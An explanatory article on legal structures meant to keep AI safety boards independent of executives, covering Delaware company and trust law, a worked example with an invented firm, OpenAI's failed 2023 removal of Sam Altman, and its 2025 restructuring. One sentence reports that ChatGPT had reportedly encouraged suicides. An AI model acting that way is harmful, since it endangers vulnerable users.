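# Governance structures that keep AI safety boards independent of company executives

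## What an independent safety body is and the legal forms that create one

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have given people outside management a say over safety. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and a committee of the foundation's board has authority over the release of new models. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a trust can elect a majority of the directors. Other developers have tried board committees and advisory councils. Each of these is an oversight body, meaning a board, trust or committee meant to check a company's executives on safety.

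The argument for an independent safety body is that executives answer for revenue and for keeping up with rivals, and delaying a model can hurt both. People whose pay and standing don't depend on the launch may decide differently. Whether their decision stands depends mostly on company law, trust law and contracts, and less on the founders' sincerity.

### How a US company is run

OpenAI and Anthropic, like many US companies, are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law supplies most of the rules. Stockholders own the company's shares and elect its directors, who form the board. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages the company or directs the people who do. Unless the bylaws (the company's internal rulebook) provide otherwise, the board also chooses the officers and decides how long they serve, so it can normally fire the chief executive. Stockholders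 can remove directors, usually by a simple majority and without giving a reason. Directors cannot remove a fellow director, a rule that Delaware's business court, the Court of Chancery, repeated in a 2010 case covered in Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation*.

The charter, formally the certificate of incorporation, ranks above the bylaws. It creates the classes of shares and, as the Delaware Code requires, sets out the powers of each. The default in the Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter is one vote per share, but a charter can grant more or fewer. Changing the charter normally requires the board to propose an amendment and then a majority of the outstanding shares to approve it. Both steps are necessary, according to a law-school text on Open Casebook, so stockholders cannot start an amendment themselves.

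Pellworth, an invented company, builds AI models. It has a million shares, each worth $10,000 and carrying one vote. The founder, who is also the chief executive, owns 200,000 shares, the staff own 100,000 and outside investors own 700,000. The seven directors are the founder, three people the investors nominated, and three outsiders who know about AI safety. The investors have 70 per cent of the votes, so they can choose all seven directors if they act together. The board passes a resolution that makes the three outsiders a safety committee and requires their approval before any model goes on sale.

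### Why an ordinary committee depends on the people it checks

Pellworth's committee has a veto only because a board resolution grants it. A Delaware board committee has only the board authority that the resolution or the bylaws give it, and a board can normally pass another resolution to withdraw a power it granted by resolution. The founder and the three investor directors hold four of the seven votes, enough to end the veto at a single meeting. These four directors cannot remove the outside directors from the board, but the investors can, and a chief executive usually has considerable influence over whom the company nominates next.

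Directors depend on the company for both their pay and their information. The board sets the pay of all directors, including outside directors. The engineers who test Pellworth's models work for the chief executive, who decides their budget and promotions, and the committee mostly learns what those engineers and their managers choose to report. Delaware law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, so a director runs little legal risk by not checking those reports. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) points out that many directors work only part-time and rely on what management gives them, and argues that directors need an independent ally inside the company, such as internal audit.

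Advisory councils outside the board are in an even weaker position. Google shut down its AI ethics council one week after announcing it, amid opposition to some of its appointees. Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, and nine of the eleven members resigned. Schuett and colleagues cite both as design failures, but Axon's is more useful here because its board was three years old and had members willing to object, yet their strongest option was to resign.

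### Six questions to ask of any oversight body

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that an organisation has control over its AI systems only if identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to step in. They reason largely from older safeguards, such as referees and stock-exchange trading halts, so their paper is better read as a checklist than as evidence about AI companies. Still, their conditions describe fairly well what Pellworth's committee lacks. Put in terms of who holds which power, they come down to six questions:

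1. Who appoints the members?
2. Who can remove them?
3. Who pays them and their staff?
4. What must executives tell them, and how early?
5. What can they stop?
6. Who can change the rules that settle the other five?

A good answer to one of these questions does not make up for a bad answer to another. Pellworth's committee does well on the fifth question because it can stop any release, but badly on the sixth because four directors can take that power away. If a body's members have secure seats but no right to information, they might not learn about a launch until it is public.

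The fifth question also needs an answer from practice as well as from documents. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a power to stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". The warning is fair, but an unused veto may still restrain executives, who may never ask for approval if they expect a refusal. Rosenbacke and colleagues partly allow for this, since they would rather know how many decisions changed after a challenge than how many ended in a stop.

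### A nonprofit parent

Keeping power from executives usually means giving it to someone with a different fiduciary duty. A fiduciary duty is a director's or trustee's legal duty to act loyally and carefully for a defined beneficiary or purpose. The directors of an ordinary company owe this duty to the company and its stockholders. A fiduciary duty binds only the people who hold the office, and it has little force unless someone has standing, the right to sue over a breach.

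A nonprofit parent is a charity with enough voting power in a business to choose the business's board. The charity has no stockholders, and its directors cannot take a share of its earnings. They often choose their own successors, and they owe their duty to the charitable mission. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, offers *The Philadelphia Inquirer* as a model. The nonprofit Lenfest Institute owns the newspaper, which is a for-profit company that can accept investment.

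A mission cannot sue, so the state attorney general, the state's chief law officer, enforces the duty on the public's behalf. Public officials have the most leverage when a charity wants to change its legal form. When the Californian health insurer Health Net gave up its nonprofit status in 1992, regulators made it transfer 80 per cent of its equity to a separate nonprofit foundation, which gained majority control. But officials choose which cases to pursue, and the public has little power to make them act. In Ebrahim's view, the attorneys general of California and Delaware were too lenient with OpenAI when it restructured in 2025.

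The charity's duty to its mission binds only the charity. Directors of the business beneath it owe their duties to that business, and the business's investors owe no duty to the mission. The charity's board may also be able to rewrite the charity's purposes. Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* subchapter, a majority of the governing body of a corporation without stock can amend the charter without an outside vote, unless the charter requires one. An attorney general may still object.

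A charity can control a business without owning most of it, because a company can split votes from profits by issuing a special share. Ebrahim reports that the OpenAI Foundation owns 26 per cent of the business and appoints all of its directors. Ebrahim also reads the 26 per cent stake as giving up nearly three-quarters of the Foundation's control, but that figure measures only its ownership.

### A purpose trust holding a special share

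A special share carries a power, such as electing certain directors, that is out of proportion to its monetary value. A golden share is a special share with little or no economic value that carries a veto or an appointment right. Delaware law protects such shares fairly well. A charter can let one class of shares elect one or more directors, and under the Delaware Code only that class can then remove those directors without cause, though stockholders as a whole can apparently still remove them for cause, such as fraud. The class must also consent to any charter amendment that would adversely change its powers. Mergers fall under other sections of the Code, so a careful drafter explicitly extends the veto to them.

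One option is for a trust to hold the share. In a trust, trustees own property but must use it for someone else's benefit, and the beneficiaries can sue if the trustees misuse it. A purpose trust serves a stated purpose and has no beneficiaries, so it is unclear who would challenge misuse. Some states limit how long a purpose trust can last if its purpose is private and non-charitable. Under the Pennsylvania Statutes' *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary*, for example, nobody can enforce such a trust for more than 21 years.

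Delaware's section on these trusts contains no such limit and allows any declared purpose that is not impossible to achieve. In place of a beneficiary, the trust has an "enforcer", a person with the right to take the trustees to court. Under the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 12 and Title 13*, in force since August 2025 and applicable to older trusts too, the trust document can name the enforcer. If it names nobody, or nobody is left who is willing to serve, the Court of Chancery can appoint one. Unless the document provides otherwise, a person with an interest in the purpose beyond that of the general public can ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer. The enforcer is normally also a fiduciary, and the parties can modify the trust out of court only if any enforcer in office consents or does not object.

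Much therefore depends on whom the document names as enforcer. It can give one person exclusive standing to enforce the trust, and if that person is friendly to the company's executives, the trustees may never face a challenge from anyone else. Under the Delaware General Assembly's *Chapter 89*, the trust's creator can also sue to enforce it or choose others to do so. If no enforcer is in office, fewer people have to agree to a change. Another statute, from July 2026, created a way to fill vacant trust offices, including the enforcer's, but it requires the unanimous consent of the beneficiaries, according to Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2026 Legislative Update* (2026). A trust without beneficiaries can hardly use it, so the court probably remains the fallback.

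Suppose Pellworth amends its charter and issues one special share to a purpose trust. The share pays no dividend but elects four of the seven directors, while the investors and the founder elect the other three. The trust's four directors can dismiss the chief executive and decide how long the safety committee keeps its veto. Removing the share's power would require a board resolution, which the four directors can block by voting together, then a majority of the stockholder vote, and then the trust's consent. This arrangement improves Pellworth's answers to the first, second and sixth of the six questions.

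The trustees owe their duty to the trust's purpose, but the four directors they elect to Pellworth's board owe theirs to Pellworth and its stockholders, as do the other three directors. The trustees can replace a director who disappoints them but cannot give that director orders. They also have no automatic right to information about the company, so they need a contract that entitles them to it.

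An oversight body's founding documents may contain an override, meaning any lawful way for someone else to remove, outvote, dissolve or bypass the body. Morley, Berger and Simmerman describe one in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. A large enough majority of stockholders can change Anthropic's arrangement without the trustees' consent. The three helped draft this override as the company's outside counsel.

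### A public benefit corporation

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors have a wider duty than usual. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires them to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit named in the charter. The form does not create an oversight body or give anyone a veto, and stockholders still elect the board in the usual way.

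The balancing duty is also easy to satisfy. A director meets it with a decision that is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". If Pellworth were a PBC, its board would have a good defence against stockholders whether it held back a profitable model on safety grounds or released it over the safety committee's objections. Owning the company's stock does not by itself count as a conflict of interest in such decisions. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who fails to balance properly has not breached the duty of loyalty. That matters because a charter can excuse directors from paying damages for careless decisions but not for disloyal ones.

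Few people can bring a case. Directors of a PBC owe no duty to members of the public on account of the public benefit, so somebody harmed by Pellworth's model could not sue on that ground. Stockholders can sue, but only if the plaintiffs together own at least 2 per cent of the outstanding shares. Ordinary Delaware companies have no such minimum for suits that stockholders bring on the company's behalf, as Open Casebook notes. If the company's shares are listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2 per cent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Pellworth is worth $10 billion, so the plaintiffs need 20,000 shares worth $200 million while it is private, but only 200 shares worth $2 million once it lists. Listing therefore lets many more stockholders sue, though they may well be suing because the board was too cautious.

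A Delaware PBC must report to its stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years. Ebrahim describes an annual report that also goes to the public, but a PBC has to report annually or publicly only if its charter or bylaws require it.

Giving up PBC status is not hard either. Delaware used to require approval from two-thirds of the outstanding shares, but cut that to a majority in 2020 (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2020). The current Delaware Code sets no special vote for it, so the ordinary rule for charter amendments applies, which requires a board proposal and a majority of the outstanding voting stock. The state's latest company-law changes, in force since August 2026, did not alter the PBC rules, according to the list in Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026). A company that wants to make giving up PBC status harder can write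 a higher threshold into its charter, and removing that threshold then takes a vote of the same size.

Pellworth's investors hold 70 per cent of the votes, so they can approve the proposal on their own once the board makes it. If a purpose trust elects four of the seven directors, those four can stop the board from making it. The PBC form and the trust would each achieve little alone, because the form gives those directors legal room to put safety ahead of profit and the trust gives them some assurance of keeping their seats if they do.

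### Independent of whom

An oversight body can be independent of executives and still be at the mercy of investors, or safe from both and exposed to lenders.

Founders often ask for supervoting shares, which carry many votes each. If Pellworth had no trust and each of the founder's shares carried ten votes, the founder would have 2,000,000 of the 2,800,000 votes, or 71 per cent, while still owning a fifth of the company. Investors who want faster launches could not replace the board, so a safety committee would be better protected from them. But the founder could replace all three committee members, and is also the chief executive they are meant to check. The arrangement would look much better if the founder left management and kept the shares, though it would still depend on one person continuing to care about safety.

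Investors can also influence a company without voting. The Delaware Code allows a company to make contracts with its stockholders despite the board's general authority to manage, so a large investor may get by contract what it could not get by voting. A company that needs new money every year also has to listen to potential investors, regardless of its charter. The members' own wealth can affect their independence too. A foundation whose endowment is mostly company stock loses money when it stops a launch, even if no investor can appoint or remove its board members.

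Independence from creditors is a separate issue, because a lender's rights come from a contract and not from shares. Loan agreements contain covenants, which are promises that give the lender rights, such as early repayment, if the company breaks them. If Pellworth has promised its bank a certain level of revenue, a safety committee that holds back the next model may put the company in breach. The committee can still use its veto, but doing so could lose the company its financing. If Pellworth then fails, creditors get paid before stockholders, and it is contested whether a golden share remains enforceable in bankruptcy. The laws governing nonprofits, purpose trusts and PBCs do not require lenders to consider the company's mission.

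## OpenAI's nonprofit board and the failed removal of its chief executive in 2023

In November 2023 the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days it agreed to take him back, and most of the directors gave up their seats. The board had unusually strong legal powers, so the episode is probably the best available evidence of how effective such powers are under pressure.

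### The structure in November 2023

Elon Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a charity funded by donations. By 2019 its directors had concluded that donations would never pay for the computing power they wanted, so they moved the business and its staff into a for-profit subsidiary. OpenAI (2019) described the subsidiary as a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The limit for the first round of investors was 100 times the amount they put in.

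Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and eventually committed up to $13 billion. By 2023 it owned 49 per cent of the subsidiary, according to Fried and Reiter's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026). Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit's board, as Ebrahim points out, and no vote on who sat there.

OpenAI's paperwork for investors opened with a warning in a large purple box. The version that Fried and Reiter reproduce said that investors might lose everything and should view the investment "in the spirit of a donation". Employees signed similar terms, which put OpenAI's mission of safe and widely beneficial AI ahead of their financial stakes. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed OpenAI's later restructuring, notes that this mission-first duty came from the subsidiary's operating agreement, which is a contract. Such a contract can require employees to accept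 a loss on their shares, but they remain free to leave the company.

The six questions have these answers for the board of November 2023:

1. The directors elected new directors themselves.
2. Only the directors could remove a director. Delaware directors normally cannot remove a colleague, but OpenAI's certificate of incorporation made the directors the nonprofit's only members, with a member's right to elect and remove.
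3. The independent directors held no equity. Only a minority of the board could have a financial stake in the business, and directors with a stake could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The 2019 announcement does not mention any staff working for the board.
4. The published rules did not set out what executives had to tell the board, or when.
5. The board controlled the subsidiary completely, so it could dismiss any executive and stop any product.
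6. The board could probably rewrite most of the rules on its own, within the limits of its contracts with investors and of what an attorney general would tolerate.

The fourth answer was the weak one, in practice as well as in the documents. Toner, an outside director, testified that she learned about ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter. According to Robertson and Lopatto (2026), she added that she was used to the board not being very informed.

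### The five days

On the morning of 17 November the board had six members. Altman, Brockman (the chair) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked for OpenAI. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. In 2019 the board had eight directors, five of them outsiders. With only three seats in 2023, the outsiders needed one more vote for a majority to remove Altman, and Sutskever voted with them.

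At noon the four told Altman on a video call, without Brockman, that they were removing him as chief executive and as a director. Microsoft had only a few minutes' notice. OpenAI's public statement (2023) gave a single reason, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and so hindered its work. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to keep his job. He quit that day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported three more departures, including that of the director of research, Jakub Pachocki.

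Microsoft publicly supported Murati and the partnership while privately pressing for Altman's return. Thrive Capital and other investors also campaigned for his return, and OpenAI's senior managers negotiated for it alongside him. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One director replied that the "destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission". The director was probably right about the law, given the agreements everyone had signed, but the remark is unlikely to have reassured employees.

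The directors also looked for somebody else to run the company. According to CNA's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, Sutskever confirmed in court that they met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. The talks did not lead to a merger. The idea was consistent with OpenAI's 2019 declaration that it would merge with a like-minded organisation, even if investors got nothing, to avoid a race that left no room for safety.

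On Sunday 19 November the board replaced Murati, who had been working to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. The four directors told staff in a memo that dismissing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. Within hours, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would join it, with colleagues, to lead a new AI research team.

On Monday, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees, or 91 per cent, signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

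The board agreed on 21 November to rehire Altman, though the public announcement is usually dated to the 22nd. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a member. Microsoft received the right to send a non-voting observer to board meetings. Altman did not get a board seat until March 2024.

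### How a board with full control came to give way

The board kept all its legal rights during those five days. No court ruled against it, and the investors had no votes. After Friday it had four members, three of them outsiders, so D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still had a majority after Sutskever changed his mind. They could apparently have kept Shear in office and refused every demand. Because only directors could elect directors, the old board had to approve the people who replaced it.

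The board had no control over where people chose to work. OpenAI's staff could have moved to Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no power, leaving the directors in complete control of a subsidiary with about 70 employees. Microsoft's offer was a lawful way around the board and therefore an override in the sense used here, though nobody had to carry it out.

Not all of the 700 people who signed the letter did so out of confidence in Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety, according to trial coverage carried by Sarkari Forms. Sutskever called his own signature a "Hail Mary" to save the company from destruction, according to Mint's *Ilya Sutskever makes bombshell revelation on OpenAI-Anthropic merger*. Once enough people seemed ready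 to leave, even those who worried about safety had a reason to sign, since OpenAI could not protect anyone without staff. Some people therefore probably signed because many others already had.

Employees also had money at stake. Aprill and Chan Loui cite a reported value for the business of $80 billion to $90 billion. That autumn, the press reported that Thrive was preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares at around that valuation, which would have let staff sell some of their shares for cash. An employee with one ten-thousandth of the company would have held $8 million to $9 million on paper. Thrive or any other buyer seems unlikely to have paid that price for a company whose founders had left and whose board contemplated its destruction. A *Harvard Law Review* note that Fried and Reiter cite calls employees with equity "superstakeholders", on the theory that they will care more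 about profit than about the social mission. Both this theory and Campbell's explanation fit the letter, and the signatures are not evidence of which applied.

Sutskever also had a large stake, which he testified was worth about $5 billion in November 2025 and about $7 billion by the following May. Its value when he changed sides is less clear, and he gave a reason other than the stake for changing. Still, OpenAI's rule against conflicted votes covered only directors' decisions, and no comparable rule could prevent employees' financial interests from influencing a staff letter.

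Besides supplying capital, Microsoft helped provide the computing power to run OpenAI's systems (O'Brien, 2023). It did not publicly threaten to cut this off, and its first statement promised to continue its support. But its offer to Altman was credible partly because it had the machines his team would need. If the board had tried to rebuild OpenAI with new staff, it would have had to rely for computing on the company that had just hired the old staff. This is an inference from the two companies' positions, not from any recorded threat.

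The directors made all this worse by explaining almost nothing. At the board's request, Sutskever had compiled a 52-page document on Altman's conduct, but the public got only one sentence of explanation. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* recounts that even Shear, the board's own appointee, threatened to resign unless the directors produced evidence of wrongdoing. Altman said in court that the board told him little beyond the claim that he had been less than forthcoming, according to Quartz (2026). The directors may have had reasons for caution, such as protecting colleagues who had complained in confidence. But employees had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation they couldn't check, and Microsoft's offer gave them an alternative to staying.

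### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers, acting as a special committee, hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023 to investigate. The firm read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board. OpenAI released a summary of the findings in March 2024. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes that the company did not release the report itself.

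According to the summary, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. The board's public statement of 17 November had accurately described its reasons. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease problems within management and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. WilmerHale criticised them for acting on a shortened timetable, without giving key stakeholders advance notice, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It concluded that they had acted within their "broad discretion" to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

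The finding that the board acted within its discretion supports the view that its legal authority was never in doubt, and is somewhat credible because it did not help the side that won. The other findings deserve more caution because the two directors who oversaw the review owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back, and nobody outside can check how the lawyers weighed the evidence without the underlying report. The finding that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal is also weaker than it sounds, because hardly any conduct obliges a board to dismiss a chief executive and the board never needed to meet that standard.

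After the review, the board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman and returned Altman to the board. It elected three more directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former president of Sony Entertainment; and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. It also tightened the conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. The hotline was a modest improvement on the fourth question because it let employees report concerns without going through their managers.

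### What the witnesses said under oath

Much more became public through *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable purpose. The court unsealed partial depositions from 2025, and most of the people involved testified at the trial in spring 2026. A jury rejected Musk's case that May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The dispute was about OpenAI's turn to profit, so the verdict did not settle whether Altman had misled his board.

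Sutskever testified that he had considered acting against Altman for at least a year before the vote and had discussed it with Murati "for a long time". He had gathered evidence of what he described as a "consistent pattern of lying" and of Altman setting executives against one another. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* (October 2025), he confirms that his memo to the board included screenshots.

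Toner traced the decision to remove Altman to a conversation in which Sutskever confided his concerns. She described a "pattern of behavior" with no single cause, involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to board oversight, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). McCauley said that smaller interactions during her time on the board had made her doubt whether she could trust him, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk-OpenAI feud*. Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports. Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (2026) recounts her claim that he had also wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an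 internal safety review.

Altman rejected this account. He admitted to "misunderstandings" but said "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. None of these witnesses was neutral. Sutskever and Murati now run competing AI companies, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats, and Altman was defending his job. But Sutskever's testimony is somewhat more believable because it could have damaged a company in which he owned billions of dollars of shares.

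The testimony about the directors' motives fits WilmerHale's summary better than the story that circulated in November 2023, in which a cautious faction tried to stop a reckless one. Fried and Reiter, relying mostly on press reports, still write that safety was apparently part of the motive. The two accounts are probably closer than they look, because a board that can't trust what its chief executive tells it can't judge whether the products are safe. Directors could dismiss him purely over candour and still be protecting their ability to oversee safety.

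### Independence beaten by money, or a badly run dismissal

One interpretation is that no board could have won. The directors were as independent as the law could make them, yet they lost to Microsoft, which supplied cash and computing power, and to employees who held valuable shares. Another is that the directors wasted a strong position because they had no successor who would stay loyal, had not prepared Microsoft, and did not share their evidence. Sutskever testified that he stayed off the internet for most of the weekend and at first did not know of Microsoft's plan to absorb the staff, which suggests that the removal was not carefully planned.

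WilmerHale's criticisms support the second reading, but they can't establish that better preparation would have worked. That reading has trouble explaining why Sutskever and Murati, the two best-informed insiders, signed the letter, since both knew the case against Altman. Sutskever had written the 52-page document, and Murati had discussed removing Altman with him at length and had her own complaints. Publishing the document might have persuaded other employees, but it would not by itself have removed the fear that the company was about to collapse. A loyal successor and an understanding with Microsoft might have removed that fear, if Microsoft had been willing to give one.

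Fried and Reiter argue that directors who answer to nobody are liable to overreach, harming both investors and their own mission. At OpenAI, Altman stayed, while most of the directors and several safety-minded researchers, including Sutskever and Murati, eventually left. Their other example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors decided in 2021 to end sales through an Israeli licensee, against the wishes of its owner, Unilever. In 2022, Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to sell there permanently.

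The paper compares only two cases, and Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Its causal claim about OpenAI is also weak, because Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for a year and might well have left anyway. The comparison is still useful because Unilever also got what it wanted by bypassing directors who kept their seats.

My-money-or-my-mission explanations are easy to assert after the fact, and better evidence would have to come from details that remain private.

 

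Payroll and share records could show whether employees with little or no equity signed the letter as often as those with millions at stake. If they did, the share sale explains less of the letter's support than it seems to. A rush of signatures after Microsoft's announcement would suggest that employees signed because they could bypass the board by moving to Microsoft, while a rush before it would suggest anger at an unexplained dismissal. Microsoft's internal records might show whether it would have kept supplying OpenAI if the board had refused to back down, and on what terms it would have hired 700 people.

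The most informative evidence would be a second dismissal by a board that had lined up a successor, secured its computing supply and told staff its reasons on the first day. If that board also had to reverse itself within a week, preparation would look much less important than money. On the present evidence, preparation might have given the directors more time, but they would still have needed Microsoft and most of the staff to accept the decision.

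## How investors and two attorneys general reshaped OpenAI, 2024 to 2025

After November 2023, OpenAI's investors still had no vote on who sat on the nonprofit's board. But OpenAI needed their money to pay for its next models, and from 2024 some of them made their funding conditional on a new corporate structure. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The nonprofit kept a reduced form of control, probably because the attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged the plan in court.

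### Money with conditions attached

In *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that many potential investors had turned down recent funding rounds because the company could not offer ordinary shares. They said the investments it did secure "are conditioned on near-term structure changes".

According to press reports, investors in the 2024 round could turn their investment into a loan or take the money back if OpenAI did not restructure, and SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, could cut its later commitment if OpenAI missed a deadline. The contracts are private, so the exact triggers and the size of SoftBank's cut are uncertain, though the lawyers' letter confirms that conditions existed. Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist who followed the restructuring for a year, put the amount OpenAI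 might have had to repay at $26.6 billion. SoftBank approved the remaining $22.5 billion of its commitment around the time the restructuring closed.

Any restructuring still needed the nonprofit's agreement, but these conditions made refusing very expensive. The nonprofit's directors had presumably accepted the deadline themselves, since the nonprofit controlled the subsidiary that took the money.

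People disagree about how badly OpenAI needed the change. In a letter to a regulator, its lawyers pointed to rivals' planned spending for 2025, up to $65 billion at Meta and $75 billion at Google, though OpenAI had good reason to stress its need for money there. Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, argued that a cap on returns of 100 times the investment hardly limits fundraising, and that the real purpose was to escape the mission. But the caps reduce investors' returns only if OpenAI becomes extraordinarily valuable, as Obsolete points out, so investors who insisted on removing them probably thought that was a real possibility.

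### The nonprofit's planned exit and the reversal of May 2025

News broke in September 2024 that Altman planned to take control away from the nonprofit's board, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Under the plan OpenAI published in December, the business would have become a public benefit corporation and run itself, while the nonprofit hired staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have had no more power over the business than any other minority shareholder.

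Two campaigns opposed the plan for OpenAI's nonprofit to give up control of the company. In April 2025, former employees and others signed Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which argued that this would breach the nonprofit's duty to its beneficiaries. In a petition available from the San Francisco Foundation, a group of charities and labour leaders asked California's attorney general to move OpenAI's charitable assets to independent nonprofits.

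On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The business would still become a public benefit corporation, with the same mission as the nonprofit, and would still drop its profit caps. Ten days later the company's lawyers told California that the petition attacked a plan that no longer existed. They added that the nonprofit's charitable assets were mainly its stakes in the business, and that nobody had diverted them.

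Not For Private Gain replied that the nonprofit's control would be much weaker under the new plan. The old subsidiary's operating agreement had put the mission before profit, but the new company would not have to do so unless its charter required it. The final charter did require it, but only for safety and security.

OpenAI may also have kept the nonprofit in charge to prevent a hostile takeover. In February 2025, Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit in a bid that OpenAI's lawyers called a sham. The *Financial Times* reported that month that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off a takeover, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). A nonprofit that nobody can outvote protects the mission from investors, but it also protects managers from a hostile buyer if the nonprofit's directors side with the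 managers.

The attorneys general spent the summer negotiating the details. Kathy Jennings of Delaware had opened her review in October 2024 and hired her own lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. Under Delaware law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In September 2025 she and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, wrote to the board about reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides. OpenAI also had some leverage. Its executives told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company might leave California, although Altman later wrote that he had told Bonta it would not threaten to leave if sued.

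California signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on 27 October 2025. Delaware issued its statement of no objection the next day, and the restructuring closed. Not For Private Gain's comparison of the three arrangements comes down to the following. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.)

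| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Full control of management | A minority shareholder's | Appoints directors, can remove them, and can veto safety decisions |
| When mission and profit conflict | Mission comes first | Directors balance them | Mission alone counts on safety and security; otherwise directors balance them |
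| Nonprofit's financial claim | Reportedly about 2 per cent, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly 9 to 19 per cent | 26 per cent, plus a warrant |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | None | None beyond the powers in the first row |

### Who received what

At closing, the OpenAI Foundation held 26 per cent of OpenAI Group, a stake worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent. The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

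Microsoft could have blocked the restructuring, and in return for agreeing to it received shares and better terms of access to OpenAI's technology. Under the previous deal, its access would have ended once OpenAI declared that it had built AGI. Microsoft now has access to OpenAI's models through 2032, including any AGI, and an independent panel must verify any AGI declaration. As a result, the nonprofit lost its best chance to keep the most powerful systems off the market.

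Whether the Foundation got a fair price depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. At a valuation near that of 2025, 26 per cent is much better than 2 per cent. Obsolete considers an extreme case, based on the economist Anton Korinek's estimates, in which OpenAI is worth $30.9 trillion. Under the caps, Microsoft would have kept less than 1 per cent of that and the nonprofit would have received most of it. Under the new terms, ignoring later share issues, Microsoft's 27 per cent would be worth about $8.3 trillion and the Foundation's 26 per cent about $8 trillion, plus whatever the warrant added. Outsiders cannot calculate the break-even point because OpenAI has not published the warrant's terms or the details of the caps. OpenAI replies that the directors had independent financial advice and approved the deal unanimously.

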